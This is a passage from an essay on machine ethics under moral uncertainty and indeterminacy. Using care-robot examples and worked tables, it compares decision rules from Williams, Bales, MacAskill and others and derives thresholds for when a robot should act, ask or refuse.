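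This seems to me to handle conflicts better than any fixed table, because it shows people what they have to decide and then stores the decision. It may not scale easily, because the number of ways to qualify the rules doubles with each rule in the conflict. Two rules have four combinations and twenty have more than a million, although many will be inconsistent or decide nothing.

The larger problem is that a machine may have to act before anyone resolves the conflict. Ju and van Eijck observe that even doing nothing is a way of acting, and that in some situations every available action violates a prohibition. They suggest moving to the least bad state the agent can reach, but leave the details to future work. Wright's constraint makes the program reach some ruling, but gives no basis for preferring one ruling to another if nobody with authority is available.

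Designers can reduce the problem by running such a program on many imagined situations before they release the machine and asking lawmakers to settle every case that has more than one solution. But designers won't think of every case, and a self-driving car that meets the stop sign outside the military base has to stop or drive on before anyone amends the law.

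## Choosing an action when the verdict is undecided

A robot that receives the verdict "undecided" still has to do something, but a single "undecided" value isn't enough to select a response, because the response depends on why the verdict is undecided. If the action is neutral, the robot is free to choose. If no norm covers the action, it needs a default rule, and if norms conflict, it needs a way to prioritize them. If the verdict is uncertain, the robot needs more evidence or has to act cautiously.

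The label "uncertain" can cover both what philosophers call uncertainty, where there is an answer that the agent doesn't know, and indeterminacy, where no fact settles the answer.

### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) illustrates the difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy with a promise. You may have promised Mary at a party that you would vote for her, and you have since learned that Fred has much better policies. Suppose that promises are binding. If you can't remember what you said, you are uncertain whether you ought to vote for Mary. But if you remember every word, and know that your words were ambiguous and that you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough, then you have all the relevant facts and they don't settle whether you promised.

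The care robot could face both uncertainty and indeterminacy. Suppose a nurse asks each visitor for consent to recording. If the robot didn't see a visitor's answer, it is uncertain whether the visitor consented. If it saw the visitor shrug and mumble, it may be indeterminate whether the visitor consented. The nurse's notes could end the uncertainty, but they can't show whether a shrug was consent if there is no answer yet. A decision can create that answer, either because the visitor responds clearly or because the hospital rules that shrugs don't count as consent.

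Moral indeterminacy can come from comparing different kinds of good, as well as from vague words such as "promise" and "consent". In another of Williams's examples, you can deliver a bag of goods to an arts charity or to a homeless charity. Even if you know exactly how much good each donation would do, there may be no fact about how much art is worth one person's night indoors. If a correct exchange rate exists but nobody knows it, the problem is moral uncertainty instead.

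Some philosophers think indeterminacy is a kind of uncertainty. According to Timothy Williamson, vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover, because the boundaries depend on tiny details of how everyone uses the words. On this view, the shrug either was or wasn't consent, and the robot can treat the question like any other unknown fact. Williams finds this hard to apply to the word "permissible". If another community used the word as we do to guide action and assign blame, but applied it to different acts, we would think they disagreed with us about morality, not that their word had a different boundary. So the boundary of "permissible" doesn't seem to shift with usage, though Williamson's explanation requires it to.

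Adding a penny to one of the two charity donations would probably leave you just as torn as before. It would settle the matter if you were simply unsure which donation was better and the odds were exactly even, which suggests another difference between being torn and being unsure.

### Acting when no fact settles the matter

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) shows why the usual method of weighting outcomes by probability doesn't carry over to indeterminate cases. In its example, Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, and someone called Omega comes out. The machine changes people so much that no fact settles whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha, who cares only about Alpha's own future, can spend some money on a last party or invest it and make Omega rich. The numbers give each outcome's value to Alpha.

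| Option | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Have the party | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving the machine, the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for the party, so Alpha should invest. When survival is indeterminate, it has no such probability, and the table gives no way to combine its two columns.

One approach treats an undecided verdict as a truth-value gap, like the undecided value in the Kleene tables, and permits any option unless "this option is wrong" is true. Williams gives a counterexample in which you have promised to bring someone a blue object, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. It is indeterminate whether the fork is blue, so "bringing the fork is wrong" is not true. The rule therefore permits the fork as freely as the spoon, although you should obviously bring the spoon. A robot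 that checks only for true prohibitions would also treat the two options as equally permissible. With degrees of truth, an agent can avoid this mistake by choosing the option that is permissible to the highest degree.

Williams's own proposal, "mind-making", keeps two-valued logic. An agent may choose any option that isn't definitely wrong, but it must make up its mind about the underlying question and stick to the answer. If the robot treats a shrug as consent today, it must do so tomorrow. An agent that switches back and forth can end up definitely worse off than if it had kept to either answer. Williams adds that a moral agent will still bring the spoon when it can, because an arbitrary judgment is an unreliable way to do the right thing.

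The demand for consistency over time is controversial. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory and defends the view that no basic rules of rationality link what we do at different times. A robot should probably be consistent anyway, since patients and visitors need to know what it will do.

#### Options that are never better

*Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) shows that avoiding options that are definitely wrong isn't enough. We can build a case of the same form in which the robot, after the visitor's shrug, can make a video, a full transcript or a one-line summary for the nurse. If the shrug counts as consent, the video is best, then the transcript, then the summary. If it doesn't, the nurse must discard whatever the robot made. The video is then the worst option because it is the most intrusive, and the other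 two are equally good.

Suppose only the best options are permissible. No option is best on both readings, and the summary is tied for best on one of them, so Williams's rule allows it. But the transcript is better than the summary on one reading and equally good on the other, so there is no reason to choose the summary. Bales therefore excludes any option that another option beats in this way.

That still leaves the question of compromise. Suppose Bertha, who is purely selfish, will enter the Cabinet in a week. She can have $100 now, have $1,000 go to the person who comes out, or have $50.01 go to each.

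| Bertha's choice | Same person | Different person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 later | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $100 now | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $50.01 each time | $100.02 | $50.01 | $150.03 |

No other option beats the split payment on both readings, but it looks like a poor compromise. Compared with taking $100 now, it gains two cents on one reading and loses $49.99 on the other. Bales suggests that people who want to allow compromises could add up each option's value across all the readings and choose the option with the highest total.

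Ranking actions by how many readings permit them gives the same order as treating each reading as equally probable, so in practice it comes close to treating indeterminacy as uncertainty. The ranking also depends on how the readings are counted. If a designer splits the reading "a shrug counts as consent" into two slightly different definitions of consent, that view gets twice the weight.

### Expected choiceworthiness

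*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a rule for moral uncertainty called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness according to a moral theory is a number for how strongly the theory supports it. For each action, the agent multiplies each theory's number by its credence in that theory, or how confident it is that the theory is correct, and adds the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

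A simpler rule would be to follow the theory you think most likely, but the result can depend on how finely you divide the theories. Suppose you have 60% credence in utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, and 40% in a rival theory. You then notice that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and give each 30%. The rival is now the theory you think most likely, so you would follow it, even though the two versions of utilitarianism still agree about the choice you face.

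We could choose the action most likely to be right, but that rule ignores how wrong the alternatives might be. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Susan, who can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She is 50% confident that the chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. A permissible act scores 0, a slightly wrong one −10 and an extremely wrong one −100.

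| Option | Chimpanzee doesn't matter | Chimpanzee matters | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to the human | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Split it | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Give it all to the chimpanzee | −100 | 0 | −50 |

Splitting the drug is certainly a little wrong, but it is the sensible choice because it avoids a 50% risk of doing something terrible.

Suppose a three-valued program labels an action "forbidden" if it is wrong under every theory, "permitted" if it is wrong under none, and "undecided" if the theories disagree. Splitting the drug is forbidden, and the other two options are undecided. A robot that prefers undecided actions to forbidden ones would reject the best option and pick one of the two worst. The labels omit the probability of each theory and the amount at stake.

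#### Should moral doubts count at all?

MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment as factual uncertainty. They imagine Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which it was before she could decide what to order.

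Williams thinks an agent's moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what the agent morally ought to do. On this view, only factual probabilities belong in the calculation, and the values come from the correct moral theory. That may be the right standard for judging people, but it gives little help to designers who don't know which theory is correct. If they build in their favourite theory, the robot will act as if they were certain of it.

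### Comparing moral theories

We need a common unit to add up choiceworthiness across moral views. Suppose the robot's designers have 80% credence in a view on which recording guests is good because it protects the patient, and 20% in a view on which it violates the guests' privacy. Recording scores +10 on the protective view and −50 on the privacy view, and not recording scores 0 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of recording is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the robot shouldn't record.

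But nothing in the privacy view requires a score of −50. Halving all its numbers leaves its ranking of actions and gambles unchanged. Recording then scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = +3, so the robot should record. Critics conclude that there is no fact about how a unit on one theory compares with a unit on another.

A natural choice of unit can also let one theory dominate. In an example that MacAskill and colleagues report from Brian Hedden, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness. One theory values total happiness and the other values average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the policy ranks higher unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the theory that values the average.

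MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are still easy. For example, two versions of utilitarianism might agree about everything except whether animals count. It is natural to give human welfare the same value in both and use that to fix the unit. Similarly, if the robot's designers agree about the patient's safety and disagree only about how much privacy a guest can expect, they could use the value of the patient's safety as the common measure. This method would help much less if they disagreed about what makes any action right.

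Another approach is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same spread. If the designers did this using only the two options of recording and not recording, the gap between the options would be the same size under both theories. The theory with the higher credence would then always win, and the stakes would again have no effect on the result. The rescaling has to use a wider range of actions to show that an issue matters more under one theory than under another.

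### Recent proposals for AI systems

AI researchers have not settled on one method. *MET* (2026), which concerns moral reasoning in several languages, gives a language model a list of approaches and prompts it to select those that suit the situation. They include committing to one moral framework, comparing several, choosing the most probable answer, maximizing expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. These approaches can give different answers, as Susan's case shows. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) weights consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and prioritizes avoiding catastrophic failures over achieving great successes.

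*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that the weights should depend on the situation. Its example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient in one room or scarce insulin in another. A rule to help people in immediate danger favours the patient. The robot's rough utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, because it predicts that the blockade will last and that many diabetics will need the insulin. But the robot has little time or computing power, and a better analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon.

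Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the option whose consequences the robot can't predict well, and leave it unchanged for the other. They prove that this can violate the principle, which most people take for granted, that an action every theory ranks higher should also rank higher overall.

Suppose, in a variation on the example, that utilitarianism scores the insulin 30 and the patient 20, while a different rule-based theory scores them 2 and 1. Each theory starts with a credence of 0.5. For the insulin only, we multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 and rescale the credences to add up to 1, which gives about 0.09 and 0.91. The insulin then scores about 4.5. The patient, scored with the original credences, gets 10.5, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories rank the insulin higher.

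Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. But it does seem to be a reason to handle the doubt differently. The robot is unsure whether the blockade will last, not whether utilitarianism is correct about the insulin. If it can estimate the chance that the blockade will last, it can include that in the utilitarian score and leave the credences unchanged. Their method may be more useful when the robot can't make even a rough estimate.

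### When to ask

Often the robot can do something besides acting or refusing, which is to ask. The same kind of calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that recording the visitor is forbidden. Suppose that recording wrongly has a cost of 100, refusing wrongly has a cost of 10, and asking has a cost of 2 because it interrupts people. Suppose also that asking always gets the correct answer. The expected costs are:

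- Record: 100*p*
- Refuse: 10(1 − *p*)
- Ask: 2

Asking is better than recording when 100*p* is more than 2, which means *p* is above 0.02. Asking is better than refusing when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 2, which means *p* is below 0.8. The robot should therefore record if *p* is below 0.02, ask if it is between 0.02 and 0.8, and refuse if it is above 0.8.

| *p* | Record | Refuse | Ask | Best choice |
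|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | record |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | ask |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 2 | ask |
| 0.9 | 90 | 1 | 2 | refuse |

The range is lopsided because recording wrongly is much worse than refusing wrongly. A robot that asked only when the probabilities were nearly even would record at *p* = 0.05, although it should ask.

As the loss from asking increases, the range of *p* in which asking is best shrinks from both ends. It disappears at *p* = 1/11, where recording and refusing have the same expected loss, 100*p* = 10(1 − *p*) ≈ 9.1. If the loss from asking is greater than that, the robot should never ask. In general, if the loss is *A* for wrong action, *R* for wrong refusal and *Q* for asking, then asking is best when *p* is between *Q*/*A* and 1 − *Q*/*R*. This range exists only if *Q* is less than *AR*/(*A* + *R*).

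The answer may also be unreliable. If the robot mishears the visitor 5% of the time and always follows what it heard, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.05 × (100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)). Asking is then best only when *p* is between about 0.026 and 0.52. Above 0.52, the robot should refuse without asking, because the risk of mishearing a refusal as consent is too great.

Machine learning has a standard method for deciding when to abstain. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow proposed in 1970 that a program that sorts items into classes should abstain when its expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from abstaining. Yiyu Yao's "three-way decisions" extend the idea. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes a program that accepts, rejects or defers, using two thresholds it computes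 from the losses. The threshold in Ternary Moral Logic's sample code, by contrast, is fixed regardless of the losses.

The calculation depends on accurate estimates of the losses and probabilities. Liu, Yao and Li call estimating the losses a main difficulty in applying the method. In this example, doubling the loss assigned to a wrongful recording halves the lower threshold to 0.01. The designer also has to check that the robot's probabilities are accurate, for example by checking whether recording was forbidden in about 5% of the cases to which the robot assigned a probability of 0.05.

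#### Can a prohibition have a price?

Some people will object that a cost of 100 treats a visitor's right to refuse as something the robot can trade away. At *p* = 0.01, the robot knowingly accepts a small risk of violating that right. But a robot that refused every action with any chance of breaking a rule could hardly do anything. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) attributes this point to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The usual alternative is to forbid an action only when the probability of a violation is above some limit. If the limit depends on how much good the action would do, however, the rule starts to resemble utilitarianism.

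A designer can combine the two approaches by having the robot discard actions that clearly break certain rules, then choose among the rest by expected value. Han and colleagues use this order in their logic programs. The robot would still need a limit for actions that only might break a rule.

### When waiting does harm

So far, asking has carried a small fixed penalty. In an emergency, the penalty for waiting depends on what the robot should have been doing in the meantime. Take the patient who has missed an insulin dose and wants to keep it private. Suppose there is a 30% chance that reporting is forbidden, and that the penalty is 10 for wrongly reporting and 100 for wrongly staying silent.

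Reporting at once has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and staying silent has an expected loss of 0.7 × 100 = 70. If a doctor can answer immediately and asking adds a loss of 2, the robot should ask. If the answer takes an hour, and the delay adds a loss of 20 whenever the robot should have reported, asking has an expected loss of 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 16, so the robot should report without waiting.

If the robot cannot ask anyone, we compare only the remaining options. In the recording example, the robot should then record when *p* is below 1/11 and refuse when it is above. The designer should pay attention to this threshold because it determines what the robot does at night or when the network fails. The firefighting robot cannot ask anyone either, because both rooms will burn down if it waits too long.

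Another possibility is to do part of the action. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) includes a dilemma in which an AI controls a system for cooling the climate. Releasing particles now would prevent deaths in a heat wave, but early evidence suggests that the release might disrupt the monsoon. The criteria for a good answer include partial or regional release and monitoring the results, which came only from a language model, and considering a duty to inform humans, which came only from people.

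Both lists have something useful. A small release could save some lives while the AI gathers evidence and informs people. But if even a small release could irreversibly disrupt the monsoon, it may carry most of the risk for only part of the benefit, like Bertha's split payment.

### Hypothetical retrospection

Kolker and colleagues implement Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection. The machine works out the possible outcomes of each action and checks whether the choice would be defensible in hindsight under each one. Suppose you can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. You should toss the coin, because even if you lose, you can defend having taken a good chance of something much better than an apple, whereas you couldn't defend having passed up that chance.

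The program treats each possible outcome of an action as an argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of another action attacks this argument if it is better by some moral principle and the other action had prospects at least as good beforehand. For each action, the program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments are not attacked, then chooses the action with the highest total. Designers can supply exact probabilities or words such as "probable", which stands for 75%, plus or minus 12 percentage points.

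Kolker and colleagues try the program on one invented case. A student asks a university's automated library for help the night before a test. The library has data showing that all the other students borrowed the same book, but recommending it would mean using that data without their permission. If the library recommends the book, the student has a 60% chance of using it. The student's chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out.

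A pass counts as +1. The table gives the expected utility of each action for three values of being found out.

| Value if others find out | Recommend | Ignore | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |

In each test, the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility. This is because, when there is only one scale of value, no outcome of the action with the highest expected utility can be attacked, while every other action has at least one outcome that can. The procedure therefore makes the same decision as maximizing expected utility, but adds an explanation that people may find natural.

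It can differ from expected utility when some values are treated as immeasurably more important than others. In a fourth test, being found out is immeasurably worse than failing, and the program ignores the book. This ranking again discards probabilities. The program would ignore the book even if the chance of being found out were one in a million, because no improvement in the student's prospects could compensate.

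The last test adds a rule against misusing data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule, so all of them are attacked and the action scores 0. Ignoring the book scores 0.3, because the program can't defend it if the student fails, so the library ignores the book. The printed algorithm seems to handle this conflict differently from the text. It records neither attack when the two theories attack in opposite directions, which would give ignoring the book a score of 1. The choice is the same here, but the difference could matter in other cases.

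Kolker and colleagues treat ignoring the book as an action that needs its own justification. But the library scenario has only two options, and asking the other students for permission isn't one of them. A designer would have to add asking as a third option, with its own outcomes and probabilities, because the program doesn't generate options or outcomes itself. The test also doesn't show whether people would agree with the program's choices.

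### NAEL and graded belief

In *NAEL*, Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) propose a system that combines deontic logic, including axiom D, with graded beliefs. For each belief, the system stores degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1.

These numbers distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence, which a single probability does not. Suppose the claim is "this visitor has consented". If two equally reliable nurses give opposite answers, the robot might store (0.5, 0.5, 0). If nobody has said anything, it would store (0, 0, 1). A single "undecided" value would be the same in both cases, and a single probability might be 0.5 in both. But a new report from another nurse would probably change the robot's view much more if nobody had reported before, which matters when the robot decides whether to look for more evidence.

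NAEL tries to choose actions that minimize "global expected free energy", which roughly measures how surprising and uncertain the future is likely to be for all the agents and the environment. In the example, a machine distributes water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. It can give the communities 70% and 30% and the sanctuary nothing, or give each community 40% and the sanctuary 20%. The machine chooses the second plan if that plan has lower global expected free energy, even if the plan conflicts with short-term obligations.

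Lerma and Peñaloza call this a simplified simulation, but they report no measured results and no values for the two plans. The role of the deontic operators is also unclear in the example. An earlier stage is supposed to remove actions that violate ethical principles, or are likely enough to violate them, yet the final choice can override an obligation, so a designer would need to know which obligations cannot be overridden.

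It is also worrying that the system may give a community lower priority if its data is very uncertain. A village with broken sensors could then get less water because nobody knows how badly it needs it. Sending someone to check would be better, and NAEL does allow the machine to move its sensing drones. Lerma and Peñaloza acknowledge that the calculations may be intractable in large applications, that the results may be hard to interpret, and that guaranteeing ethical safety remains an open problem.

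### The borders of the undecided zone

People often want a third value because a sharp line between permitted and forbidden seems arbitrary. Taking one drop of blood from a healthy volunteer is permissible and taking all their blood is not, yet no single drop seems to make the difference. Philosophers call this kind of series a sorites, and Williams treats such cases as strong evidence that permissibility itself can be indeterminate.

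A third value creates two sharp lines instead of one. If some amounts of blood are permitted, some undecided and some forbidden, there is a last permitted drop and a first forbidden one. Adding more values for amounts on the border between "permitted" and "undecided" only creates more borders. Degrees of truth replace these jumps with a gradual change, but it is hard to see why a given amount should be permissible to degree 0.61 and not 0.62. A machine also has to stop drawing blood at some particular point.

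This is a serious objection to a logic that presents its third value as an accurate description of vague moral concepts. It matters less for the thresholds in the recording example, which mark where the robot should change its behaviour and don't imply that recording becomes morally different at *p* = 0.02. At *p* = 0.021, recording has an expected cost of 2.1 and asking has a cost of 2, so a robot that gets the threshold slightly wrong loses very little.

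The designer may not know the losses precisely either. If the loss from a wrongful recording could reasonably be anything from 50 to 200, the lower threshold could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.01. It seems sensible to follow Williams's advice about indeterminacy by choosing a figure in that range and applying it consistently.

A more practical problem is that small risks can add up. Suppose the same visitor comes 50 times, and each time there is a 1% chance that recording is forbidden. On each visit, recording has an expected loss of 1 and asking has a loss of 2, so the robot never asks. Over 50 visits, the expected loss from recording is 50, but if one answer would cover them all, the robot could have asked once for a loss of 2. In that case, it should calculate the threshold for the whole series and ask if *p* is above 0.0004.
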